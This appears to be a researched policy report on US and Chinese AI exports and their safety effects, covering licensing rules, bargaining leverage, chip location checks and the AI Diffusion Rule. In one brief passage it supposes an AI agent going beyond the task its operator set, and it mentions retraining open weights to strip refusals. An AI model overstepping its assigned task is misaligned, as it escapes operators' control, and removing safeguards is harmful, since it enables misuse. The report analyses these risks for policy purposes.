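# Safety consequences of the competition to export national AI technology

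## What is exported, and the two arguments about safety

The United States and China are the main suppliers of artificial intelligence to the rest of the world, and each government wants other countries to build on its companies' products. Officials and companies call the layers of these products the AI stack: chips and the data centers that house them, cloud services, models, security software, and the applications people use. The best-known American sellers are Nvidia (chips), Amazon and Microsoft (cloud services), and OpenAI and Anthropic (models). In China, Huawei sells chips and computing equipment, while DeepSeek and Alibaba publish models that anyone can download. Customers include companies and governments in countries such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Malaysia, Brazil and Kenya, which host or buy technology from one or both sides.

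American vendors make far more AI chips than Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, cites estimates that Chinese factories made between 200,000 and 805,000 AI chips in 2025, too few for China's own needs. It expected American vendors to make about 11 million that year. Chinese firms compete better when a buyer needs little computing power or is content with a free model. Huawei and other Chinese firms are also expanding aggressively in Europe and Latin America, according to *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI ‘national champions’* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

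Governments want foreign adoption for the revenue and because early sales tend to last. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Sam Winter-Levy, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, points to high switching costs in cloud services and applications, which favor whichever country's firms arrive first. Some American officials also believe that a model spreads its makers' values on privacy and free speech to its users. And a country that depends on a supplier has a reason to listen to it. Buyers know this too, and Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have strong incentives to hedge between Washington and Beijing, according to IFP. Buyers who fear a future cut-off may keep American products out of their critical operations.

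### What crosses the border

An exported chip is a physical object, and once it arrives, its owner decides what runs on it and for whom. The seller can refuse further orders but cannot easily recover chips it has already sold. IFP judges that a direct sale ends both visibility and control when the hardware crosses the border.

When a customer rents computing power, the chips stay in a data center that a cloud company operates, at home or abroad. The customer sends in data and programs over the network and receives results. An American operator can check who the customer is, record how much computing the customer uses and in what pattern, and revoke access. IFP prefers this form of export for countries that are not close American allies. It also recommends confidential computing, hardware that keeps data and model weights encrypted during processing, to reassure foreign governments that the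 operator cannot read their data. This makes oversight harder, because an operator who cannot read the data can measure a customer's workload but has more difficulty telling what it is for.

Exporting access to a model transfers even less. Users send prompts to the developer's servers and receive answers. The developer keeps the model, can filter both prompts and answers, and can close an account.

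A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can be copied as a file. Anyone with a copy can run the model without asking anyone's permission and can train it further, including to remove its refusals. Open-weight models, such as those DeepSeek publishes, are exported by download, often with no contract negotiation and no record of who has copies. A developer can also put a closed model's weights in a foreign data center to serve customers there. The developer still runs the model, but the secrecy of the weights then depends on that site's security.

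Sellers often bundle the layers. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* reports that a complete package under the US government's promotion program must contain hardware, data pipelines, models, security measures and applications. Chinese companies sell "all-in-one" machines that combine chips, software and an open-weight model for use on the buyer's own premises. Most go to customers inside China, though IFP found one from Huawei and the speech-technology firm iFlytek that is advertised as having sales to nearly 70 foreign countries. The buyer of such a machine gets both the chips and the weights, and the seller need not keep control of either.

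### Licences, re-exports and the Bureau of Industry and Security

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a given buyer or place. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, grants these licences for AI chips. Its definitions, set out in BIS's *Part 734*, cover more than the everyday meaning of "export". Shipping a rack of servers from California to Malaysia is an export. If the Malaysian owner sends the rack on to Vietnam, that is a re-export, and if the owner sells it to another firm in Kuala Lumpur, that is an in-country transfer. BIS can require a licence for all of these. It also claims authority over some goods that foreign factories make with American technology, which matters because Nvidia's chips are largely made in Taiwan.

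Whether an item under BIS authority needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going and who will use it. Where a licence is necessary, BIS publishes how it will review applications. Under a presumption of denial, applicants should expect a refusal, while under case-by-case review BIS weighs each application on its merits. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS can also vet a buyer in advance as a validated end user and then let it receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment.

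These rules grew up around physical goods, and they fit the other layers unevenly. Until November 2026 Chinese companies could rent, in data centers outside China, advanced American chips that they could not buy without a licence, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. BIS then acted against this practice with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips bound for any data center that rents large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. (The text of the rule speaks of "Super Intelligence", the wording that US agencies have used in place of "artificial intelligence" since Executive Order 14434.)

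The same rule, however, deleted the control-list entry for model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. That entry came from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced. The regulations also exclude published software and information, including open-weight models. American controls therefore restrict chips the most, rented computing power in part, and models hardly at all.

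### Three things that "safety" covers

Much confusion in this debate comes from the word "safety", which people use for at least three concerns.

Security of hardware and weights means preventing diversion, in which chips pass to someone the exporter did not approve, and theft of the model by spies or insiders. The remedies are locks, encryption, staff vetting, customer checks and inspections. IFP's proposed baseline for large exports (customer verification, cybersecurity requirements and measures against smuggling) almost entirely concerns this kind of security.

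Safeguards against misuse stop people from getting harmful help from a model, such as help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Developers train models to refuse such requests. They also filter prompts and answers, and watch accounts for suspicious patterns.

Controlling how a system behaves is a separate problem, because a model can do damage even when nobody is trying to misuse it. For example, an agent with access to a company's computers may go beyond the task its operator set. The remedies for this are testing before release, limits on what the system can access, and incident reporting.

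Success on one of these is little evidence of success on the others. A data center with excellent guards and encryption may run a model that refuses no requests. If a model does refuse harmful requests but sits on a poorly protected server, a thief can copy it and train the refusals away. So an export deal with strict security terms may control who has access to the chips without setting any requirements for how the models behave. American officials also want to keep advanced computing power from China's military and intelligence services, and a rule can serve that aim well without making any model harder to misuse.

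### Winter-Levy's three visions

Winter-Levy's December 2024 paper was an early statement of the policy choice. He drew on dozens of interviews in the United States, the Gulf and India, and sorted the views he heard into three strategies, which he called crude and stylized.

Supporters of control would keep the best chips, the largest computing clusters and the most advanced model weights within a small group of countries: the Five Eyes intelligence partners, treaty allies such as Japan and the Netherlands, and perhaps some other democracies. India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the UAE would stay outside. Supporters tend to expect sudden and very large advances in AI. They worry that a host government could steal weights from a data center on its soil or seize the building, and that new competitors at the frontier would leave every developer less time for testing.

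Supporters of diffusion want American companies to sell AI abroad quickly and widely, including open models. Many think AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, so a short technological lead matters less than broad use. They say export controls drive customers to rivals. For example, American limits on satellite exports may have helped foreign space industries grow. On safety, they argue that countries cut off from American chips may lose interest in joint work on AI risks.

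The middle course is to use exports as leverage, with Washington selling country by country in return for commitments. Winter-Levy cites Lennart Heim, then at the research organization RAND, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI, who want to use chip licences to spread safety and security norms. A buyer might have to report AI incidents, protect model weights against theft, set up a national AI safety institute, or make its data centers identify their customers. Winter-Levy believes the Biden administration was moving toward this approach.

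The strategies mix in practice. *Export Controls and Export Promotion*, a paper from the AI governance research center GovAI, argues for making American AI the default in key foreign markets while enforcing strong security standards there. Two arguments about how the export contest affects safety underlie the disagreement over how far to go.

### The spread argument

The pessimistic case has three premises:

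1. Competition for export markets puts more AI capability in more places and hands.
2. The safeguards arrive weaker than the capability.
3. Rivalry makes sellers and exporting governments ask for less.

Whether competition adds capability depends on what buyers would have had without it. Announcements are a poor guide to what gets built. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced plans for a one-gigawatt data center in Kenya in May 2024, but construction had reportedly not started by September 2025, partly because too few customers wanted the computing power. If the United States held back its most advanced systems, some countries would go without that capability, because Chinese factories could not fill the gap. Holding back small systems and free models would change much less.

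Wider use does not necessarily weaken safeguards. A hospital in Nairobi that queries an American model on the developer's servers can have the same filters and account monitoring as a hospital in Ohio. Weaker safeguards are more likely when the buyer receives the chips or the weights, because the buyer then chooses which safeguards to keep.

The claim about rivalry is causal and the hardest to establish. Winter-Levy describes a plausible mechanism, in which conditions take time to negotiate and the delay helps the rival. Microsoft complained repeatedly about the wait for licences for its partnership with G42, and Emirati sources told him that Chinese officials used the delays to portray Washington as an unreliable partner. IFP prefers cloud services because the American operator keeps control, but it also urges American firms to sell self-contained boxes that can run without a network connection,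 so that China does not have that market to itself. Both examples show pressure toward looser terms, but proving the claim would require a case in which a seller or a government dropped a safety term because of a rival's offer.

A version of the argument also applies to frontier development. Winter-Levy warns that if exports of large computing clusters let a third or fourth country develop the most advanced models, more competitors would join a two-way race, and each developer would have a stronger motive to cut testing short. That danger concerns how systems behave, so good security at the data centers would not remove it.

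### The leverage argument

The optimistic case has four premises:

1. Buyers want something the exporter can withhold.
2. The exporter uses this to demand safety terms.
3. The exporter can see whether the buyer keeps them.
4. The exporter acts on a breach.

The production figures for chips are good evidence that Washington can gain leverage over buyers by withholding them, at least for now. It has less leverage where a Chinese product would meet the buyer's needs. While Saudi Arabia faced American limits on advanced chips, it expanded its joint ventures with Alibaba and the Chinese AI company SenseTime and invested $400 million in the model developer Zhipu AI.

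Washington could also use its bargaining power for goals other than safety. Winter-Levy lists distance from Huawei, better trade terms, votes at the United Nations and military bases as things it might want in return for its chips. A government that uses its leverage to get these has less left to secure incident reporting or customer checks, so tough terms don't prove that a deal is safe.

An exporter's ability to see how its technology is used, and to act on what it sees, depends on the layer it exports. A cloud operator has records of its own customers and can cut one off. BIS may carry out checks abroad after a shipment, but its officials are to respect the host country's laws as far as possible, and the buyer already has the chips. The exporter can then only threaten to refuse future supplies, which would lose it sales and confirm other buyers' fears of dependence. The leverage argument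 depends on all four of its premises. The spread argument describes a real harm even if only its first two premises hold, and its third explains why the harm would grow.

The two arguments conflict only over what exporters ask for under competition. Otherwise, both can be right. Suppose a third country orders several thousand advanced American chips for a national data center. No Chinese supplier can match the order, so the country accepts guards, customer screening and inspections. Local developers then download a Chinese open-weight model, train it to stop refusing harmful requests, and run it on those same chips. The exporter's leverage has secured the hardware but has not stopped a model with weakened safeguards from spreading. To address that, Washington would have to set a condition on what the chips may run and find a way to check compliance.

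## When an exporter can make a condition hold

Whether a buyer would accept a limit on what its chips may run depends first on how badly it needs them. An exporter's leverage is the gap between what the buyer gets from that exporter and what it would get from its next best alternative, which may be buying from a rival country or another firm, or building something at home.

### The gap between two offers

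Suppose a third country wants a national data center and, after subtracting the price, values the American offer at 100 and the Chinese offer at 60. It will accept conditions that reduce the American offer's value by up to 40, because beyond that point the Chinese offer is better. If the Chinese offer improves to 85, the limit falls to 15, even though the American product is as good as before.

Some conditions cost far more than others. Guards and staff vetting are a small part of a data center's budget, but turning away customers can ruin its business. Malaysia does not require data centers to disclose their end users, and people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. A Malaysian operator might agree to inspections but refuse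 a ban on Chinese tenants.

A higher price reduces the same gap. If the American seller charges 30 more, the buyer's advantage falls to 10, and so does the room for conditions. If a dominant chip maker already charges as much as buyers will pay, its government has little to bargain with unless the company gives up some profit.

Now suppose two American firms each make the offer worth 100. The buyer's next best offer is the other American one, so neither firm has any leverage. If the first asks for conditions that reduce the offer's value to the buyer by 20, the second can win the order with conditions that reduce it by 15. The first can answer with 10, and so on towards zero. Both might prefer to sell with conditions, yet whichever insists on them loses the sale. Sellers of nuclear reactors are also tempted to drop conditions to win orders. Buyers can exploit this competition. According to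 Lawfare, Ethiopia took years to win back bargaining power over a telephone network it had come to depend on, and it needed a second Chinese supplier to do it.

A government can stop the bidding with a licensing floor, a minimum set of conditions that every seller under its authority must impose. If the floor lowers the value of either American offer by 30, to 70, the buyer still prefers it to the Chinese offer, which is worth 60. The floor restores the leverage that the two firms competed away, but that leverage is limited to the gap in value between the American and Chinese offers. If the floor lowers the value by 50, the buyer goes to China and accepts no American conditions. Once the Chinese offer is worth 85, the buyer goes to China even if the floor lowers the value by only 30.

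Companies set some conditions even without a floor. The Straits Times reports that Nvidia asks its cloud partners for certain information about their customers and caps their Chinese business at 49 percent of the services they offer. If the industry's estimate for Malaysia is right, a cap at that level would hardly constrain an average operator there. Nvidia loses sales when its partners turn customers away, so it has little reason to set a cap low enough to make them do so.

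### After the chips arrive

Many of the conditions a buyer agrees to at signing, such as screening tenants, only begin to cost money once the data center is running, and by then the buyer has the chips.

Suppose a buyer agreed to ongoing obligations that cost it 30, and would risk its future American supply by dropping them. If the next generation of American hardware is worth 50 to the buyer and the Chinese equivalent is worth 40, losing American supply costs it only 10. The buyer then gains 20 by breaking its promise, even if the exporter is certain to find out. An exporter can reduce this problem by requiring the expensive work first, such as a finished security perimeter before the first rack ships. It can also deliver in stages, so that the buyer is always waiting for something it wants.

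The exporter can still withhold the next generation of chips, repairs, software updates and access to cloud services. This hurts the buyer more when chips improve quickly. Nvidia's H200, from late 2023, performs 4 quadrillion operations a second in an 8-bit number format common in AI work, while its R200, due in late 2026, performs 17.5 quadrillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. A commercial cloud company stuck with the older chip would soon lose customers, but a ministry that wants one data center for tax records could use it for years.

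A refusal of this kind affected Malaysia in November 2026. From 19 November, BIS required licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted qualifying companies with American headquarters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants*. The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia then told Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around its chips, to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia. Shares in YTL Power, whose group is one of Nvidia's Malaysian partners, fell 10.4 percent on news of the halt.

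### Selling chips and running a cloud

An exporter that keeps operating the equipment has more to withhold, and can do so more selectively.

| | Chips sold to a local owner | Cloud service run by an American company |
|---|---|---|
| What the exporter can see | Who ordered the chips; with suitable hardware, roughly where they are | Who the customers are, how much computing they use and in what pattern |
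| What it can refuse | The next order, repairs, updates | A new customer or a larger allocation |
| What it can switch off | Usually nothing | One account, or the whole site |

An exporter can more easily carry out a threat to punish violations when it can act against a single account. If a chip seller discovers one prohibited tenant in a Malaysian data center, it can only punish the owner, which also harms the owner's lawful tenants. A cloud operator can close the prohibited tenant's account and keep the rest of its revenue.

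A cloud service also widens the gap each year, because customers build on its databases, management tools and applications, which makes moving away more expensive. IFP contrasts this with selling only the hardware, after which a Chinese company can install its own cloud platform and applications on the American chips. The buyer would then depend on China for everything that runs on the hardware.

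By IFP's count, American companies supplied more than half of the investment in AI data centers outside the United States as of 2025, but directly operated only a little over a quarter of those facilities. Other operators decide whom the rest serve. The exemption in BIS's November rule encourages American operation, and The Business Times reports that analysts at Malaysia's Kenanga Investment Bank expect demand there to shift towards American customers and operators without links to China. Even an American operator would lose control if the host government seized the building.

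### Building the condition into the chip

Some of the cloud operator's powers could be built into the hardware. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a rebuilding.tech proposal by the policy researcher Tao Burga, would tie the number of chips a buyer may import without a licence to the chips' security features. Burga wrote it for the 2025 rules, which let a firm in a partly restricted country import up to 1,700 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, worth about $42.5 million, each year without a licence. The rules did not limit the number of firms per country, so smugglers could set up shell companies for a few thousand dollars each and import the full quota through every one.

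Under the proposal, the limit in places that BIS distrusts or suspects of diversion would fall to 200 chips. A buyer could have the original 1,700 if BIS had certified the chip model as "High Security". To get the certificate, the manufacturer would have to show that the chips had at least one of two features, and that tampering with them was difficult or easy to detect:

- *Location checks.* A server at a known place sends the chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes. Since signals cannot travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. The method narrows the location to tens or hundreds of miles, enough to show that a chip is in Malaysia and not in Shanghai.
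- *Limits on use.* The chip might need a renewable licence to keep working at full speed, or its links to other chips might be too slow for training large models.

The proposal changes the seller's incentives. Nvidia could sell each such customer up to 1,500 more chips a year if it made the chips easier to control, so a condition that otherwise reduces its sales would increase them. The condition would also bind every American chip maker, so none could undercut the others by leaving it out.

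Location checks are the more practical part. Nvidia has already built them into its Blackwell generation, according to IFP. An owner can disconnect a chip to avoid the check, but the missed check would alert BIS. Faking the location of thousands of chips would be hard, though rebuilding.tech concedes that a state with physical access to them might manage it, so the proposal offers China and Russia nothing. Renewable licences would give an exporter more leverage, because it could withdraw something it had already delivered, but a wary buyer fears exactly that. If the risk of a remote shutdown lowers the American offer's value to the buyer from 100 to 80, the original gap of 40 shrinks to 20 before the exporter has asked for anything.

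### Whether the exporter would carry out the threat

Cutting off a buyer also loses the exporter sales, so the buyer can expect the exporter to forgive a small breach unless the exporter believes that other customers are watching and will imitate a breach that goes unpunished. A government can threaten a cut-off more credibly than a company can, because the company, not the government, loses the revenue.

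Cutting off a buyer for a known breach teaches other buyers to comply. But if an exporter cuts off customers who have kept their promises, other buyers learn that compliance doesn't protect them and have good reason to look for another supplier. The Malaysian freeze looks more like the second case. Operators had 90 days to obtain a licence by showing that they did not lease capacity to restricted Chinese companies, but executives in the region said that American officials had published no instructions on how to apply, according to The Rakyat Post. Even an operator with no Chinese tenants could therefore do little to restart its deliveries.

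Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that cut-offs drive customers away. Their main example is a June 2026 BIS order, since lifted, that led Anthropic to suspend its two most capable models. The next day the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised it as available without borders. Japan's Sakana marketed its new model as frontier capability without the risk of export controls. These examples show rivals using an American decision in their marketing. However, Z.ai must have started training GLM-5.2 before the order, and Graylin and Rosenwasser give no figures on customers who left because of the order.

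The evidence of hedging is stronger in China. After years of American restrictions, Chinese companies will supply 86 percent of their home market for AI chips by 2030, up from less than half in 2025, according to a Morgan Stanley forecast in Mint's *Huawei’s Plan to Become China’s Nvidia*. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, explained the company's preference for its own, weaker chips by saying, "We can’t be at the mercy of others forever". But China has a huge home market and a state-supported chip industry. Malaysia or Kenya could not replace Nvidia this way and would have to turn to another foreign supplier.

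### The sovereignty objection

Critics of the leverage argument say that conditions are self-defeating, because each demand reminds the buyer that it depends on a foreign government and gives it a reason to pay for an alternative. In the numerical example, if the exporter insists on conditions worth 40 today and the buyer spends the next few years raising the value of its alternative from 60 to 85, the exporter can then demand conditions worth only 15. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how countries under partial American restrictions might build a modest AI stack of their own, good enough for some autonomy, and gradually move out of American control.

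Governments are spending money on AI independence. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* cites an index, co-written by its author, of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of them are language models. Of the 40 that disclose how they were made, 23 rely at least partly on an existing open-weight model. Nobody can take back weights that have been downloaded, but the projects also need chips to run on, so chip suppliers still have leverage over them.

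The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, accepts much of the objection. It notes that in February 2026 delegates from over 100 countries adopted a declaration that defined AI sovereignty as "complete independence" from foreign platforms. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) treats fears of American "kill switches" as a commercial problem even if they are exaggerated, and recommends four remedies:

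- confidential computing for sensitive data, with federal finance to cover part of the extra cost;
- backup across borders, since a country that insists on keeping all its data at home can lose it in a crisis;
- American open-weight models for buyers who want to run their own;
- local companies as partners, as in Honduras, where the American firm MeetKai works through the state telephone company.

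The case for backup rests on a recent war in which Iranian strikes disabled two of Amazon's three data centers in the UAE. Emirati rules on keeping data in the country limited Amazon's ability to move services elsewhere.

IFP gives a similar answer but would keep more control. It would place American-run data centers inside the buyer's borders. This would be new for most of the world, since only 33 countries hosted any public-cloud AI computing in mid-2025. IFP would also offer better financing terms to persuade buyers who would rather own the hardware to choose the cloud. It is confident that Washington can insist on this, because even a tenfold rise in Chinese chip production would leave little to export after China had met its own needs.

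These replies answer part of the objection. Local data centers and encryption make American supply easier to accept, so the exporter has more room to set conditions. Importers would still fear a cut-off, because the American operator can revoke access, a power that IFP counts as an advantage. Open-weight models remove that fear, but the exporter gives up control, and CNAS acknowledges that such models weaken safeguards against risk. It recommends that the government promote only models that have passed rigorous tests for dangerous capabilities.

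### How good the Chinese alternative is

The United States has a wide lead in chips for large data centers. According to a table compiled by Tom's Hardware, Huawei's current Ascend 950 chips each perform 1 quadrillion operations a second in the 8-bit format, compared with 10 quadrillion for Nvidia's B300, released in late 2025. The Ascend 980, planned for 2029, should reach 7.2 quadrillion, less than half the speed of Nvidia's R200. Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking thousands of chips into a single system, but this uses a great deal of electricity.

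Supply is the tighter limit. Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, fewer than its customers wanted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Together, those chips would have the raw speed of about 75,000 B300s. In June 2026 Huawei was considering Ascend chips for Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). By September Xu was telling reporters that Huawei could not meet demand in China and had no plan for full international expansion, but would send limited volumes to some countries where demand was particularly strong.

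A limited supply of chips can be enough for a single government. In September 2026, Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei's older Ascend 910C for a government AI project worth about $494 million, although American officials had warned that using the chip could violate US export rules (The Business Times, *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*). On 18 November, the two governments announced that Washington would offer $50 million for the same project (The Business Times, *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development*). Malaysia keeps control of the design, purchasing and data, and participating American firms must meet its security requirements. The announcement lists no conditions on how Malaysia may use the system.

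Neither government has said that the Huawei plan prompted the offer. Still, the sequence fits the bargaining model, in which the exporter offers money and the buyer sets the terms when the buyer has a usable alternative. BIS's licence requirement took effect the next day and affected Malaysia's commercial operators, who need far more computing power than Huawei could spare. Washington can thus have strong leverage over one set of buyers in a country and very little over another. The pattern may repeat in Egypt, where Huawei wants to build a government data center and American officials have been preparing a counterbid.

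The gap is much narrower in models. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, ranked third among all model families on several combined benchmarks, according to the consultancy AKE Group's *China* (2026). Benchmark rankings change within months and may not reflect how a model performs in a Brazilian hospital or an Indonesian ministry. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter is one platform, and many large companies buy directly from developers. But if a buyer is content with a free model of Kimi K3's quality, an American developer has almost nothing to offer in return for a safety condition.

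Beijing may widen the gap again. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that it published draft export controls on 40 technologies on 16 October 2026, and that exporters had to start registering transfers at once. The thresholds for restricting a model include 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), which Kimi K3 exceeds, and a place among the world's top ten. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) explains that access through websites and online services would stay unrestricted. Running a covered model abroad would count as an export, but a Chinese company that did so on its own servers could qualify for an automatic licence, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

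The effect on open-weight models is uncertain, because the draft also promises simpler procedures for open-source exports. If Beijing uses its new powers sparingly, foreign buyers will keep downloading the best Chinese models without having to meet any conditions. If it uses them strictly, those buyers will have to rent the models from Chinese operators, who could refuse customers and close accounts as American cloud companies can.

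## Conditions by general rule: the AI Diffusion Rule and its successor

In January 2025, during its final days, the Biden administration tried to set minimum licensing conditions for the whole world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, fixed how many advanced chips each country could import, what a buyer had to do to get more, and where developers could keep the weights of their most powerful models. BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Its text still shows what general minimum conditions might include and, by comparison, how much its replacement leaves out.

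### Three groups of countries

By default, the AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, including allies. BIS granted exceptions based on where the buyer operated and where its parent company was headquartered.

Eighteen close partners had the easiest terms: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. A company based in one of them could buy chips without a licence if it signed a certificate promising not to pass them to companies from outside the group without BIS's permission. It also had to promise not to rent such companies enough computing power to train a model above the size at which BIS controlled the weights.

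The existing strict controls continued for Country Group D:5 and Macau. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the remaining group at about 120 countries, and BIS limited how much computing power these countries could import. The group included Brazil, India, Israel, Kenya and Poland.

BIS measured computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 counts for about 15,800, which gives these limits for the middle group:

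| Route | Limit in TPP | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if the government gave security assurances | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, per company per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same, in 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

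Faster chips would have counted for more toward each limit, so buyers of newer models would have reached it with fewer chips. Small orders would have needed no licence and carried no security obligations. For larger orders, BIS would have presumed approval until the country had used up its quota, and refused after that.

### Validated end users and their duties

The largest allowances went to companies that BIS had vetted through its Data Center Validated End User program. The program began in October 2024 to speed up shipments to foreign data centers that had passed a review of their physical security and cybersecurity (King & Spalding, *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway to Export*, 2024). The Diffusion Rule split the program into two kinds of status.

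A company from any country outside Country Group D:5 and Macau could become a *national* validated end user, with a separate allowance for each country where it operated. BIS set these allowances to keep each company's computing power about 12 months, or one generation, behind what the agency expected the most advanced models to need.

A *universal* validated end user had to have its headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 partners. A single authorization let it build data centers in any country outside D:5 and Macau, but it could place no more than 25 percent of its computing power outside the favored group and no more than 7 percent in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with a million H100s could therefore have placed up to 70,000 in Malaysia and up to 250,000 in all the middle-group countries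 combined. Because the limits were shares of its total, it would have had to build more elsewhere to put more in Malaysia.

In return, a company with validated status took on continuing duties:

- *Site security.* It needed a good record, or at least a credible plan, on physical, cyber and personnel security for large data centers, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a copy of the program's guidelines. The same paragraph covers compliance with American export law and respect for human rights.
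- *Ownership.* BIS restricted stakes held by governments in Macau and Country Group D:5. For companies whose shares traded mainly in the favored group, it made an exception for holdings below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower.
- *Custody.* The company could not transfer advanced chips, or computers containing them, without BIS's permission.
- *Reporting and inspection.* Applicants had to explain why they needed the chips and disclose any business with Chinese government or military bodies. They also had to keep records and let American officials inspect the site, as CustomsMobile's copy of the application requirements shows.

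A universal validated end user also had to tell BIS about a new data center 180 days before the first shipment.

These duties mostly protect hardware and weights. The human rights clause concerns how customers use the computing power, but none of the duties concern what a model refuses to do or how developers test it. Because BIS accepted a credible plan in place of a record, companies could also leave some of the security work until after they received the chips, when they had less reason to pay for it. The inspections and the growing allowance still gave BIS some leverage over these companies.

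### The control on model weights

The rule also required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. BIS feared that stolen weights would spread and lose their safeguards. It used training compute as a stand-in for capability because the two generally rise together and a developer fixes its compute budget before training starts. The requirement also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad on American chips.

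Companies from the United States and the 18 partners could store controlled weights in their own facilities in any country outside D:5 and Macau, if they met specified security standards. BIS would presume denial of license applications for nearly everyone else. Microsoft, for example, could have run a controlled model in its own data center in Brazil, but a Brazilian company could not have hosted the same model in an identical facility. Users in Brazil could still have queried the model, because the rule placed no new restriction on access through a developer's servers.

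The rule exempted open weights. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold and judged the best ones weaker than the best closed models. It also believed that, for the time being, the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks. Small companies could build products on open models, and independent researchers could study their safety. Moderate further training of an open model would not make it subject to the control.

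A second exemption covered closed models less capable than the best open one, since a thief could download something better for free. A foreign developer could therefore loosen an American safety condition by releasing an open model. Had the rule been in force when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, closed models weaker than K3 would no longer have needed a licence, however much compute their training had used. This would have done little harm to security, because those models offered an attacker nothing new. The example does show, however, that controls on closed weights can do little about capabilities that are already available for download.

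### One operator's route

If BIS had enforced the rule, a Brazilian company that wanted 30,000 H100s in early 2026 for a data center near São Paulo could have bought the first 1,700 that year without a licence. It would have had to buy directly from the exporter, not a distributor, and certify that the order kept it within the annual limit. The exporter would have reported any shipments above about 200 chips to BIS.

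For the other 28,300 chips, the company's supplier could have applied with a signed purchase order for an ordinary licence, which would normally have lasted one year. BIS would have presumed approval while Brazil's quota lasted, but this order would have used more than half of the 50,000 chips the country was allowed through 2027. Other Brazilian buyers would also have wanted chips, so the company's rivals would have had reason to apply first. The Brazilian government could have given Washington assurances about protecting the chips, which could have doubled the quota.

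With national validated status, the company could have held more chips, up to about 120,000 H100s in Brazil in the first quarter of 2026, and none would have counted against the national quota. To get that status, it would have had to show BIS its security plan, disclose any relevant Chinese business ties and agree to inspections, and several American departments would have reviewed its application. The company could have rented out the computing power or run open models on it. But hosting an American developer's controlled weights would still have required a separate licence, which BIS would presumably have refused.

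### The arguments over the rule

The rule set minimum licensing conditions, so American chip makers could not have competed for the Brazilian order by offering looser ones. It also covered chips made abroad with American technology, so the companies could not have avoided it by moving production.

Buyers could also see in advance what they would gain from better security. A validated company's allowance was due to grow eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. This worked like delivery in stages, because a company that let its security lapse risked losing the increase.

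BIS also argued that if the largest clusters and the newest model weights spread in stages, there would be time to study the risks from each generation's behavior and develop remedies first. The rule might have created that delay, but it did not require anyone to use the time for testing.

Foreign governments resented the ranking. The favored list left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland, a NATO ally. A company in Berlin could have bought chips freely, while a Warsaw company's purchases would have counted against a quota. BIS chose countries for the list based partly on their measures against diversion, which a government can adopt, and partly on whether their business environment encouraged companies to use AI for interests shared with the United States, which is a political judgment. Poland could have doubled its quota by giving assurances, and Polish companies could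 have sought validated status, but neither would have moved the country onto the favored list.

Companies objected to the paperwork, which the Brazilian example illustrates. Even sales to Japan would have needed certificates. BIS had already said that exceptions for partners, small orders and manufacturing would leave the vast majority of AI trade unaffected. That is plausible for a university buying a few hundred chips, but less convincing for a cloud company with sites in 30 countries, which would have had to keep its worldwide shares within the limits as it grew.

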